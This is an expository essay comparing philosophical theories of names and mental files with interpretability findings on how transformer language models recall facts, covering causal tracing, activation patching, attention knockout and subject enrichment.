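# Factual recall in language models: looking up an entity or matching a description

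## Mental files, descriptions and the parts of a transformer

Factual recall is the process by which a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, supplies a fact that the text leaves out. For example, a model that correctly continues "Beats Music is owned by" produces "Apple". The entity named in the query (Beats Music) is the subject, the property asked about (its owner) is the relation, and the answer (Apple) is the attribute. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses this query as its main example. In the models it examines, early layers add many attributes of the subject to the representation at the end of its name, and later layers usually extract the one that matches the relation.

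The word "Apple" doesn't appear in the query, so the model has to use something it stored during training. The name in the query could work like the label on a folder, selecting one record and bringing up everything in it, including any errors. Or the model could form a rough description, such as a music-streaming company connected with headphones, and bring up whatever stored information fits best. Both procedures would give the same answer to most everyday queries, so they are hard to tell apart by looking only at the model's answers.

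Philosophers have long had a similar dispute about people. They ask what makes a name or thought refer to one particular object, which differs from asking what selects the stored information about that object or what that information consists of. Their examples are still useful here because they are designed to separate these three questions, which are hard to tell apart in ordinary recall.

### Descriptivism

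John Stuart Mill held that a proper name has no meaning beyond the thing it names. His example was Dartmouth, a town at the mouth of the river Dart. If the river changed course, people could still correctly call the town Dartmouth. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell independently took the opposite view, now called descriptivism, that a name is short for a description and refers to whatever uniquely fits that description.

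Saul Kripke made the best-known attack on descriptivism in *Naming and Necessity*, the transcript of lectures he gave at Princeton in 1970, but he starts by granting that the reasons for the view are "really very powerful". Nobody alive can point at Napoleon, and a speaker asked whom she means by the name will answer with something like "the emperor of the French who lost at Waterloo". It is natural to conclude that her knowledge ties the name to the man, and Mill doesn't offer another account of how they are connected. Descriptivism also explains how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" (two names for the planet Venus, one from its evening appearances and one from its morning ones) could be a discovery, since the two names would abbreviate different descriptions. And it makes sense of the question whether Aristotle ever existed, by treating it as the question whether anyone fits what people associate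 with the name.

The view that each name means a single description has problems. Frege himself noticed that one speaker may understand "Aristotle" as Plato's disciple and the teacher of Alexander, and another as the teacher of Alexander who came from Stagira. Also, if "Aristotle" simply meant "the man who taught Alexander", then "Aristotle taught Alexander" would be trivially true, but historians could discover that it is false. In 1958, John Searle proposed that a name goes with a cluster of descriptions and that its bearer has to satisfy enough of them, though no particular one is required. Asked whether names have a logical connection with characteristics of their bearers, Searle replied "yes, in a loose sort of way", in a passage reproduced in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity* (2012).

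Kripke restated the cluster theory as a list of theses, which makes it exact enough to test. Collect all the properties that a speaker believes the bearer of the name to have. According to the theory, the speaker believes that some of these properties, alone or together, pick out exactly one individual. If one object satisfies most of them, or a weighted most, that object is the referent. If the vote yields no single winner, the name refers to nothing. Kripke compares the properties to shareholders, some with more stock than others and some with none that votes. One can write the vote as a score. Give each property φ₁, φ₂ and so on a weight w₁, w₂ and so on, and let φ₁(y) be 1 if the object y has the first property and 0 if it does not. Then

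S(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + …

and the name refers to y if y alone scores more than half of the total weight.

In the stronger form of the theory, the cluster gives the meaning of the name, while in the weaker form it only determines which object the name refers to. Some of Kripke's arguments apply only to the stronger form. For instance, Aristotle might never have gone into teaching, and a sentence describing that possibility is still about Aristotle, so his famous deeds cannot be what his name means. The arguments from ignorance and error count against both forms, and these are the ones that bear on how a name could retrieve stored information.

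### Ignorance, error and the Schmidt case

Most people who use the name "Cicero" think of him only as a famous Roman orator, a description that fits other people too. Similarly, someone who has heard of Richard Feynman may say only that he is "a physicist or something", which does not distinguish him from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist of the same period. According to the cluster theory, such a speaker refers to nobody, because her description does not single out one person. Kripke judges that she refers to Feynman. Even a unique description can be circular, as when a speaker says that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity but can identify that theory only as Einstein's.

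A speaker's descriptions can fail to single anyone out because she knows too little, or single out the wrong person because her beliefs are false. Kripke invented a story to show the second problem. Many people have heard only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose one of them can even state the theorem, but a man called Schmidt actually proved it. His friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and was credited with the proof. Schmidt is then the one person who fits the speaker's description, so if descriptivism is right, she has been talking about Schmidt whenever she used the name "Gödel". Kripke answers that she has been talking about Gödel and has believed something false about him.

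The story is fiction, but Kripke thought real cases were common. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms for the natural numbers, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind found them first. These people are not talking about Dedekind when they use Peano's name. Similarly, people who believe that Columbus was the first to realise that the earth is round do not refer to some ancient Greek when they use his name.

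A descriptivist can try to repair the description, perhaps by associating "Gödel" with "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". Kripke has two replies. First, suppose that most people now credit Dedekind with the axioms, while one speaker still credits Peano. The repaired description would make her use of "Peano" refer to Dedekind, but she still means Peano. Second, the repair is circular. People attribute the proof to Gödel by saying "Gödel proved it", which is an attribution to Gödel only if the name already refers to him. If everyone relied on everyone else's attributions to fix the reference, the name would never come to refer to anyone.

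Kripke replaces the vote with a chain of communication. Parents name a baby, friends and acquaintances pick the name up, and it passes from speaker to speaker, each intending to use it for the same person as the speaker before. Someone at the far end refers to Feynman because her use of the name leads back to him, even if she has forgotten where she heard it. Kripke declines to call this a theory, and he admits that not every causal chain is enough to fix a reference. "Santa Claus" leads back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably do not mean the saint. He also accepts that descriptions sometimes fix a reference. In his account, the astronomer Le Verrier may have named Neptune as whatever planet was disturbing the orbits of certain others, before anyone had seen it.

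The Schmidt story rests on a judgement about what people would be talking about, and readers may not all share it. Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich argue that speakers in Hong Kong take "Gödel" in the story to refer to Schmidt. Stanley (2008) addresses their challenge in *What Kripke Should have Said* and notes that the story is only one of Kripke's many empirical arguments against descriptivism. That seems right, and the argument from ignorance in particular does not need the story. But the remaining examples appeal to judgements of the same general kind, so the dispute is a reason for some caution about all of them.

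### Mental files

Kripke's chain is mostly outside the speaker's head. It leaves open what is inside the head of somebody who thinks about Feynman while knowing so little about him, or about Gödel while believing something false about him. One answer is the theory of mental files. A mental file is a lasting representation of one object. It collects information about the object, but its reference does not depend on that information.

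John Perry illustrated the idea in 1980 with an everyday example, which *Mental Files* (Goodman, 2024) quotes. On the first day of class, a teacher writes a card for each student. On one card, the teacher writes that the student in the first seat to the left is a woman, has blonde hair, was born in Ottumwa, studies psychology and is wearing a red sweater. Later that day, the teacher erases the seat and changes the sweater entry to record that she once wore it. At the next lecture, the remaining entries help the teacher recognise her. In principle, every entry could change and it would still be the card on that student. Perry cares most about the causal path from the later entries back to the first encounter, because this path makes them entries about the same person.

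In *Mental Files and Identity*, Recanati bases files on relations through which a person can gain information from an object, such as seeing it or hearing of it from other speakers. He calls these relations epistemically rewarding. The relation determines what the file is about. Recanati uses two terms from Kent Bach to contrast this view with descriptivism. A description gets its object "satisfactionally", by being true of it, whereas a file gets its object "relationally", by standing in the right connection to it. The person need not think about the connection, or even be able to describe it.

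False entries then don't stop a file from referring to its object. Our speaker's file on Gödel contains the entry "proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". In the Schmidt story this entry is false, but the file is still about Gödel because its contents reached her through a chain of speakers that starts with him. Recanati (2012) makes the general point that a file should not be equated with the information, or misinformation, it contains.

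Files also play a role in reasoning. Suppose someone believes that Cicero was bald and that Tully was well-read, but does not realise that Cicero and Tully are the same man. She cannot conclude that some bald man was well-read, because the two beliefs are in different files, and Recanati allows information to be combined only within a file. When she learns that Cicero is Tully, she links the files, and information can then flow between them. The files may stay separate, which is prudent if she is not quite certain that the two names refer to one man. So a file theorist expects information about an object to be connected and to become available together, which requires more than each piece being true.

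Goodman thinks the literature has never settled how literally to take the cards and folders. One difficulty is where to put beliefs about two things. The belief that Dick Holloway lives three doors down from Kent Bach could go in the Holloway file, the Bach file, or both, and the same puzzle arises for "Beats Music is owned by Apple". Another difficulty is how to count files. If each file rests on a single relation, what I see of a person and what I hear about her should go into different files, yet people combine such information without effort.

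Goodman and Gray prefer to speak of "mental filing without mental files". Minds sort their beliefs in a way that presupposes that some of them are about the same object, but this does not require containers for the beliefs. Peter Strawson, one of the first to use the card picture, offered a map as an alternative. Each object is a dot on the map, with lines running to properties and to other dots. The map explains the same things as the cards, but nothing on it contains anything else.

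Goodman has also argued that some files may get their reference from a privileged description inside them. If she is right, file-like organisation and non-descriptive reference are separate properties, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. I think this is the most useful warning to carry over to language models, where experiments can test how information is organised but cannot test reference in the same way.

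### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The models are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 and GPT-J, both small by present standards, with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. A common word is often a single token, while the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea is split into four: "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". The model has no separate slot for names, so it has to combine these fragments to process "Pietro Mennea" as a whole.

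The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues used has 48 layers, and GPT-J has 28. "Early" and "late" refer to depth in this stack, not to a word's place in the sentence. Each token keeps its own position through all the layers, so one can picture the computation as a grid, with the tokens running from left to right and the layers from bottom to top.

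At each position, layer l does the following:

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l−1) is the vector that arrives from the layer below, a(l) is the output of the attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and m(l) is the output of the MLP layer, which transforms each position's vector on its own. The sum of all three, x(l), goes up to the next layer. Geva and colleagues leave out some rescaling steps and constants for simplicity. Since every layer adds to the vector it receives, the vector at the top equals the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLP layers added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. They can use it to examine what any single component added and what happens without that addition.

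For each position, an attention head assigns weights, which sum to one, to that position and the ones before it. The head then transforms the vectors at those positions, mixes them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. At the final word "by", for example, a head might give most of its weight to "Music" and copy part of the information in the vector there. Each layer has many heads running in parallel.

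Heads copy information only from earlier words to later ones, so nothing from "is owned by" can reach the vector the model builds at "Music". That vector is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the owner, the founder or the headquarters. Any information it holds about Beats Music is therefore there before the question, which is part of why it is tempting to compare the vector to a file.

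An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the incoming vector and applies a simple function that, roughly, keeps its output near zero unless the sum is high. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is. Geva and colleagues cite earlier work that treats this as a memory, in which the pattern that activates the neuron is the key and the vector it adds is the stored value. In GPT-2, the MLP layer works on the vector after the same layer's attention heads have added to it, while in GPT-J the heads and the MLP layer work in parallel from the same starting vector.

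A neuron's weighted sum looks much like the weighted vote in the cluster theory, but this doesn't show that the neuron is matching a description. That depends on what its inputs represent. The neuron is matching a description if they represent properties, such as being a company or having to do with music, but it is using the same calculation to look up a label if they represent the name fragments "Beats" and "Music".

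After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "by" into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If recall has worked, "Apple" has one of the highest probabilities.

### Weights and activations

A transformer contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which determine what each head copies, what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds. They stay the same from one query to the next unless someone retrains or edits the model. The model computes activations, which include every x, a and m in the formula above, anew each time it processes a text. Software often keeps the activations of earlier words to save work while a text continues, but they are no use for a different text.

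The vector at the end of "Beats Music" does not exist between runs, unlike Perry's card, which goes back in the box after class and comes out again for the next lecture. Between runs, whatever the model has on Beats Music is in the weights. It might be in a compact group of weights that serves only this company, or in a pattern spread over millions of weights that also serve thousands of other entities. Either could produce much the same vector each time the name comes up, because that requires only a repeatable procedure. Anyone who claims to have found a stable file in a language model has to say whether the stable part is the weights, the vector they produce, or the way later layers use that vector.

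### Features and activation patching

A vector of several thousand numbers can't be read directly. Much research assumes that certain directions in the space of such vectors, called features, represent properties, such as being a company, or particular things, such as Apple. To measure how strongly a feature is present, researchers multiply the vector by the direction, number by number, and add up the products. A feature need not correspond to a single neuron. Researchers often look for features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

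Finding a feature in a vector shows that the information is present, but later layers may ignore it. The standard way to test what a vector causes is activation patching. Researchers run the model on "Beats Music is owned by" and save the vector at the last token of the name, at a chosen layer. Then they run it on "YouTube is owned by", where the answer is "Google". At the same layer, they replace the vector at the end of "YouTube" with the saved one and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer shifts from "Google" to "Apple", the saved vector carried enough information to change which owner the model names.

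If researchers patch at too late a layer, the swap changes nothing, because the heads at "by" have already copied the relevant information from the name. Repeating the experiment at each layer shows when that information leaves the name. In a variant called causal tracing, researchers disturb the input tokens so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore individual vectors from an undisturbed run to see which ones bring the answer back.

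Patching also has limitations. When a swap has no effect, the reason may be only that another position carries the same information. A successful swap is ambiguous too, because it replaces the entire vector, including the name, the category, the owner and anything else the vector carries. The answer would change to "Apple" whether the vector held a complete record or a bundle of properties that later layers match against what they have stored. To distinguish these two possibilities, an experiment has to change part of what the vector carries and keep the rest fixed.

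## What separates looking up a file from matching a description

To decide which part of the vector to change, we need to know what role a description would play. It might select the stored information (access), make up that information (content), or determine which object the information is about (reference). A description could play one of these roles without playing the others.

A hospital receptionist types in a patient number, and the computer opens a record. The number gives access to the record, and the record's content is a list of attributes, such as a blood type, a penicillin allergy and a broken wrist. The record is about a particular woman because doctors examined her and wrote down what they found. If one of them enters the wrong blood type, the number still opens the record, and the record is still about her. The receptionist could also search for everyone with a broken wrist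 and a penicillin allergy. That search matches a description, but it goes through the same records, with the same content, about the same patients.

When Geva and colleagues find attributes in a subject representation, this shows only what the representation contains, not how the model retrieves it, because a file made up entirely of descriptions can still be looked up with a key that describes nothing.

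### Keys and values

Research on memory has an exact way to separate access from content. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, review systems that store each item as two vectors, a key that serves as its address and a value that holds its content. They compare the keys to the index of a book, which helps a reader find a subject but contains nothing about it. To retrieve something, the system compares a query q with every key and returns a mixture of the values:

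v = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

The weight α₁ depends on how similar q is to the first key, α₂ on how similar it is to the second, and so on. A further step exaggerates the differences between the weights. In its most extreme form, this step gives all the weight to the best match, but then a little noise can produce a large error. Transformer attention heads use a softer version called softmax.

When the keys are random, similar keys do not systematically lead to similar values. Gershman and colleagues note that this roughly mimics the memory of a digital computer. At the other extreme, the keys are identical to the values, so the query matches the content directly. Most psychological and neural models of memory work this way.

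The two hypotheses about language models differ in the same way. According to file retrieval, an identifier selects a record, and it would select the same record even if the attributes in it were different. According to description matching, the query contains attributes, and the selection depends on how well they fit the stored attributes, so a large enough change to the stored attributes would change which record is selected.

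Looking up a file and matching a description both measure similarity, so finding that part of a model works as a key-value memory doesn't show which one it is doing. Gershman and colleagues describe a proof that any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors, is equivalent to a key-value memory. The two procedures differ in whether the keys encode names or attributes.

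### The Schmidt case in numbers

Suppose the name "Gödel" brings up three attributes: he proved incompleteness (weight 0.6), worked in Princeton (0.2) and was a logician (0.2). In a version of Kripke's story where Schmidt was also a logician but never worked in Princeton, Gödel and Schmidt score as follows.

| Attribute | Weight | Gödel | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved incompleteness | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
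| Worked in Princeton | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Logician | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Matching selects Schmidt. A record whose key is the name "Gödel" stays with Gödel, since the scores play no part in selecting it.

Kripke's story changes who did the proof in the real world, but a language model completing a sentence can check a description only against what it has stored. If all its training texts credit Gödel with the proof, its stored attributes will too, so Gödel will score 1.0 and both hypotheses will predict the same answer. To reproduce the case inside a model, a researcher would have to move the proof from what the model stores about Gödel to what it stores about Schmidt, while the name "Gödel" still brings up the old attributes. If the edit also changes what the name brings up, the new description fits Gödel again and the test is useless.

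Matching can also produce a blend. Softmax turns the scores of 0.8 and 0.4 into weights of about 60 per cent for Schmidt and 40 per cent for Gödel. Multiplying the scores by ten first raises Schmidt's weight to about 98 per cent. Keyed lookup can blend records too, but it is likely to blend those of people with similar names, while matching is likely to blend those of people who are themselves similar.

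A defender of matching could add having the name "Gödel" to the list of attributes. Schmidt lacks this attribute. If it has weight w, and the other weights shrink so that the total is still 1, Gödel scores w + 0.4(1 − w) and Schmidt scores 0.8(1 − w). Gödel then wins if w is greater than 2/7, or about 0.29. At w = 1, matching becomes file retrieval. Kripke's complaint about circular descriptions does not apply here, because the question is only which record the name selects, and a model can compare spellings without first settling who bears the name.

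Looking up a file and matching a description are therefore two ends of a scale. If the record stays with Gödel in one experiment, the name affects recall, but other attributes may affect it too. To find out how much, researchers have to vary the attributes that have the largest effect.

### Six predictions

Under file retrieval, the name selects the record, so two companies with the same age, city and business should be no harder to tell apart than two very different companies, as long as their names differ. Description matching predicts that a model will confuse similar companies. It also predicts that if a model has stored only that Feynman was a physicist, it will bring up information about physicists in general. A fair test needs names that offer few clues about the entity, since a model could guess from the name alone that Pietro Mennea is Italian.

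If the model looks up an entity's file before it takes the question into account, the same file should serve every relation. Disabling the component that selects the information about Beats Music for a question about its owner should then also damage answers about its founder and headquarters. With description matching, different relations can rely on different attributes. A connection with headphones might help the model find the owner, and a connection with California might help it find the headquarters, so damage to one attribute could affect only one of the answers. However, finding that the same vector serves several relations is weak evidence for a file, because a vector computed before the question has to serve them all, even if the early layers built it by matching attributes.

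Entries in a file can change while the file stays with the same entity. Suppose researchers edit a model so that it names Sony as the owner of Beats Music. If the model retrieves a file, the name should still bring up the old founder and headquarters, along with the new owner. If it matches a description, the outcome depends on how much weight the edited attribute had. In the toy example, if the model's record of Gödel starts with all three attributes, deleting Princeton lowers his score only from 1.0 to 0.8, which is still higher than Schmidt's. Moving the proof to Schmidt gives Schmidt the higher score. An edit to a minor attribute therefore can't distinguish the hypotheses. Some other answers, such as where the parent company is based, may also change correctly because they depend on the edited fact.

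Different names or descriptions can lead to one file, as "Cicero" and "Tully" do for someone who knows they are the same person. If models retrieve files, a model that has linked two names should use what it learns under one name when given the other, even if the names come with very different descriptions. If models match descriptions, two names should lead to the same information only to the extent that they bring up the same attributes. Description matching more directly explains how a query without a name, such as "the music-streaming company connected with headphones", could lead to Beats Music, because file retrieval needs an extra step from the description to an identifier. A model's failure to connect two names or descriptions doesn't refute file retrieval, since the model may have two files that it never linked.

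If the model looks up an entity like a file, something in the model has to serve as the key, whether a neuron, a direction in the vector space or a scattered set of weights. The key should appear whenever the entity comes up, across different contexts, and be absent for other entities, even very similar ones. If the model matches descriptions, the parts that recur are attributes, and other entities share each of them. A pattern unique to one entity doesn't establish a key, because a combination of shared attributes can be unique too. Twenty yes-or-no attributes allow 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. A component that stays the same when the entity's attributes change would be better evidence.

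Finally, a file can be nearly empty, like a card on which the teacher has written only a student's name. If a model looks up files, it could recognise an entity without being able to supply facts about it, and damage could affect one of these abilities and leave the other intact. If it matches descriptions instead, it recognises an entity by finding attributes that fit, so recognition and factual knowledge should improve and decline together. A model might also recognise a name without having a file or matching a description, by registering only that certain name fragments often appeared together in its training texts.

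### Mental files for a credit-scoring network

All six predictions concern access and content. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2024) make a proposal about reference in *Making AI Intelligible*, first published in 2021. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that assesses loan applicants. SmartCredit takes in a cluster of properties, C, and classifies the applicant as high risk. The bank treats this as a verdict on her. But the network seems to have nothing that works as her name, so it is unclear why the verdict is about her and not about whoever has the properties in C. If the verdict were about whoever fits C, a typing error in her application could make it about somebody else.

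Cappelen and Dever use mental files to keep the cluster of properties while denying that it fixes the reference. The file contains the properties, but what the file is about depends on where the information came from. They draw on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who held that a body of information is about its dominant causal source, and on Recanati's epistemically rewarding relations. A file can therefore be about the applicant even if it describes her badly.

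Cappelen and Dever don't think that this account carries over to machines unchanged, because Recanati's relations suit human ways of gaining information. They look for a more abstract version and use a principle of knowledge maximisation to choose between candidates. Mścisławski (2022) explains in *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?* that this means the knowledge of the people who interpret the system, not the system's own. What an output is about therefore depends partly on the interpreters' aims. For example, a bank wants to know about one applicant, while an economist could use the same outputs to study a type of borrower. Cappelen and Dever accept that a file's reference can shift while its contents stay the same, and they conclude that looking inside the system cannot reveal everything about what its outputs mean.

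This conclusion seems right if one accepts their account of reference, but it also means the account explains little about mechanism. SmartCredit could receive all of C from an application form and keep nothing afterwards, and its verdict could still be about the applicant. The proposal doesn't require a stored record, and it doesn't specify whether a name or a set of attributes would select one. In a review also titled *Making AI Intelligible*, Mahant describes the book's main points as high-level observations about how a theory of AI content should proceed.

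Mścisławski objects that the book never explains what it means by "content". He also thinks it moves from Kripke's approach to one based on mental files, and then to a theory of predication, without enough justification. When one of these tools doesn't work for AI systems, the book doesn't make clear whether the failure is permanent. The first objection matters most here because "content" can mean either the entries in a file or the claim an output expresses about the world. In Cappelen and Dever's account, that claim can change while the entries stay the same.

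### Names in language models

Most philosophers who ask whether language models refer have turned to Kripke's chain of communication rather than files. Millière and Buckner (2026) survey this debate in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that names in a model's output can refer to their bearers if the model counts as part of a linguistic community with the right historical connections. Millière and Buckner note that this assumes models produce the same words as people do, which is debatable because models process tokens that do not correspond exactly to words.

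Another difficulty is that Kripke's chain requires each speaker to intend to preserve the reference, an objection that *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises against Mandelkern and Linzen. Koch replies that the model's design takes the place of this intention, because it makes the model reproduce patterns of use in the training data. Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference. Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, rejects a more basic premise of the argument, that the history of a term generally grounds its reference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's claim that the chains extend to language models, but holds that the models' outputs can have meaning and truth-value.

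These arguments would be much the same whether a model used files or matched descriptions. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Rhee (2026) makes the related complaint that a chain may connect a name with its bearer but doesn't explain how a model selects, suppresses and combines the information that goes with the name. Rhee's alternative is a "referential profile", which includes descriptions, routes of inference, social uses and practices of correction. In a model, such profiles are spread over many numbers and may overlap. A profile resembles a cluster more than a file, but it combines access and reference, so it is unclear what the idea implies about the Schmidt case. If the profile determines who the name refers to, the proof is a reason to think it refers to Schmidt, but if the chain determines this, the profile explains only access and content.

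Millière and Buckner do not discuss mental files. The closest finding in their survey comes from Feng and Steinhardt, who studied tasks in which a model must track which attribute belongs to which entity. They found that the model adds an abstract "binding ID" vector to an entity and to its attributes. The vector links them without describing either, much as a file number would, but it applies to information in the current text, not facts stored during training.

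The survey also sets out two conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must reliably carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information to guide its behaviour. Researchers can test both by reading information out of a model's vectors and then changing it. But a representation must also be able to be wrong, and explaining how it can be wrong requires a theory of what it is supposed to represent. Suppose a model's record under "Gödel" contains the proof that Schmidt actually did. The record is mistaken if it is about Gödel but correct if it is about whoever did the proof, and the experiments would give the same results in either case.

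### From access to reference

Findings about how a model accesses a record support a conclusion about reference only if whatever selects the record also determines what the record is about. If it does, file retrieval would show that the model's names refer without descriptions, and description matching would support descriptivism.

There are good reasons to reject this premise. A model might open a record on Sherlock Holmes exactly as it opens one on Gödel, although Holmes never existed. Or suppose two models have identical weights, but one was trained on texts about Gödel and the other on texts about a different man with the same name and reputation. The models would select information in the same way, but on Kripke's account their names, if they refer at all, refer to different men. Goodman suggests that a privileged description may fix a file's reference, and a name could open such a file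 without any matching. Conversely, a person might search her memory by attributes and still refer to Feynman through a chain of speakers.

How a model accesses a record could still indirectly affect what the record refers to. If the name "Gödel" also determines which record changes when the model trains on a text about him, the name helps make Gödel the dominant source of that record. On Evans's view, the record would then be about him. This argument relies on a weaker premise, that the means of access determines where a record's information comes from. To support that premise, researchers would have to trace how training texts changed the weights, which they cannot do by testing recall in a finished model.

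## How a model builds up its representation of the subject

A correct answer shows that a model has stored a fact, but not where in the network the model uses it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to look for this location. They ran GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model that Geva and colleagues also studied, three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

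They saved the vectors from a normal run. On a second run, they added random noise to the input vectors of the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. On a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved vector, at one token and one layer, to see whether "Seattle" became likely again.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 statements. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of these points. Restoring vectors at the end of the sentence in the last layers also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP layers' contribution at the last subject token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads.

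A restored vector could help because it already contains the answer, or because later MLP layers can use it to produce the answer. To find out which, Meng and colleagues restored a vector while holding the MLP layers at that token to their outputs from the noisy run. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs. So the lowest layers probably identify the subject, and the middle MLP layers probably turn that into information the model can use to answer.

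Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in an encoding of the subject and produces memorised properties, and that attention heads copy the sum of these outputs to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. The tracing doesn't show whether the encoding consists of the name, as in file retrieval, or of attributes that earlier layers have already added.

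*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites, early layers at the name and later layers at the last token, in every language model it covers. But correct answers don't always come from recall. A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace or because her name looks Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 queries that Meng and colleagues had collected because GPT-2 XL answers them correctly. They judged that the model probably answers 510 of them using such shortcuts and that 365 concern facts too obscure for it to have memorised.

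Saynova and colleagues then built separate sets of queries and traced each one. For exact recall, the middle MLP layers again mattered most. For shortcuts and guesses, late MLP layers at the last token of the sentence mattered most. The original finding therefore holds for exact recall, but averages over mixed queries obscure it. Geva and colleagues selected their queries in the same way, so their results call for the same caution.

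### Attention knockout and the three stages

Causal tracing shows which vectors matter, but not when their contents reach the end of the sentence. Geva and colleagues answered that question with a method they call attention knockout, which sets selected scores from which a head computes its weights to minus infinity, making those weights zero. They used it to stop all heads at the last token from copying anything from the subject's name. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked at a single layer could pass through at the next.

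In the middle and upper layers, cutting off the last token from the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Cutting it off from the other words, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drops in earlier layers. So the last token receives information about the relation before information about the subject, whichever comes first in the sentence.

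Part of the 60 per cent is unrelated to the subject, because models like GPT-2 depend heavily on the first token of any text, and in many queries that token belongs to the subject's name. When Geva and colleagues left the first token connected, cutting off the rest of the subject lowered the prediction's probability by up to 40 per cent. When they left only one token of the name connected, the prediction usually survived if that token was the last one, but typically lost 50 to 100 per cent of its probability if the token came earlier.

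Based on these results and the experiments described below, they proposed that recall happens in three stages. Early layers add information about the subject to the vector at the end of the subject's name. Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the sentence. Finally, attention heads at the last token use the relation information to pick one attribute out of the subject representation.

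### Measuring enrichment

To see what the subject representation contains, Geva and colleagues treated it as if it were the final layer's output and converted it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They took the 50 most probable tokens as a sample of its contents and checked how many were related to the subject.

For this they needed a list of related words for each subject. They retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a standard search method and kept those with the exact name in the text or title, between 50 and 60 on average. They split these paragraphs into tokens and threw out common words and tokens of one or two characters, which left about 1,100 candidates per subject. The attributes rate is the share of the top tokens that are on this list:

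attributes rate = 100 × (top-50 tokens on the subject's list) / 50

A random draw from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would score about 2 per cent. The subject representation scored close to 50 per cent in the upper layers, meaning that about 25 of 50 tokens were related to the subject. The average of the input vectors for the name's tokens scored 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J, while the best single token in a name scored 19.3 and 28.6 per cent. Individual tokens in a name therefore carry some associations, but most of the related words appear only after the layers have processed the name.

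These words could come from the attention heads or from the MLP layers. To test this, Geva and colleagues set the contributions of one or the other to zero at the last subject token, for ten consecutive layers at a time, and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Removing the early MLP contributions lowered the rate by about 88 per cent, while removing those of the attention heads lowered it by less than 30 per cent.

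They also found that some of the neurons that contributed most to the MLP outputs promote words on a theme. For Mark Walters, an English footballer, a neuron in layer 10 promoted "midfielder" and "striker", but also "rebounds" and "touchdowns", which belong to other sports. They picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common such neurons are. In this case, though, the model built part of the subject representation from information that would fit many athletes.

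Early MLP layers matter more in some models than in others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing and a version of the zeroing experiment on 17 models. The GPT models and most of the LLaMA models showed the familiar pattern. In most of the Qwen models, zeroing the early attention layers also caused a large drop in related words. However, when Choe and colleagues held the most important attention layer of a small Qwen model to its noisy output, the tracing effect fell by only 8 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the most important MLP layer. They trust the zeroing more, because information can bypass a single disturbed attention layer. The drop in related words may occur because early attention gathers the fragments of a name at its last token, and without it the MLP layers receive only part of the name.

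Geva and colleagues tested whether the related words that build up in the subject vectors contribute to the answer. They took subject vectors from early layers of GPT-2 and fed them to the attention heads in later layers, as if enrichment had stopped early. The attention output at the last token then had the answer as its top word up to 50 per cent less often. Using early vectors for the other words instead had a weaker effect. The model therefore needs the enriched subject vectors to answer as well as it does.

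### Associated words and stored statements

The word lists are less tidy than the attributes rate suggests. For Iron Man, the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 include "Marvel", "comics", "suit", "armor", "Tony" and "Stark", which fit the character, but also "3", "2" and "2020". The single digits probably come from the film titles *Iron Man 3* and *Iron Man 2*. The conversion into words treats a vector as a prediction of the next token, and a number is likely to follow "Iron Man". Similarly, the list for the ice hockey player Mark Messier contains "Jr" and "Sr", which often follow men's names. Attributes also become harder to extract from late layers of GPT-J, and *Patchscopes* (2024) suggests this is because the vectors there shift towards predicting the next token.

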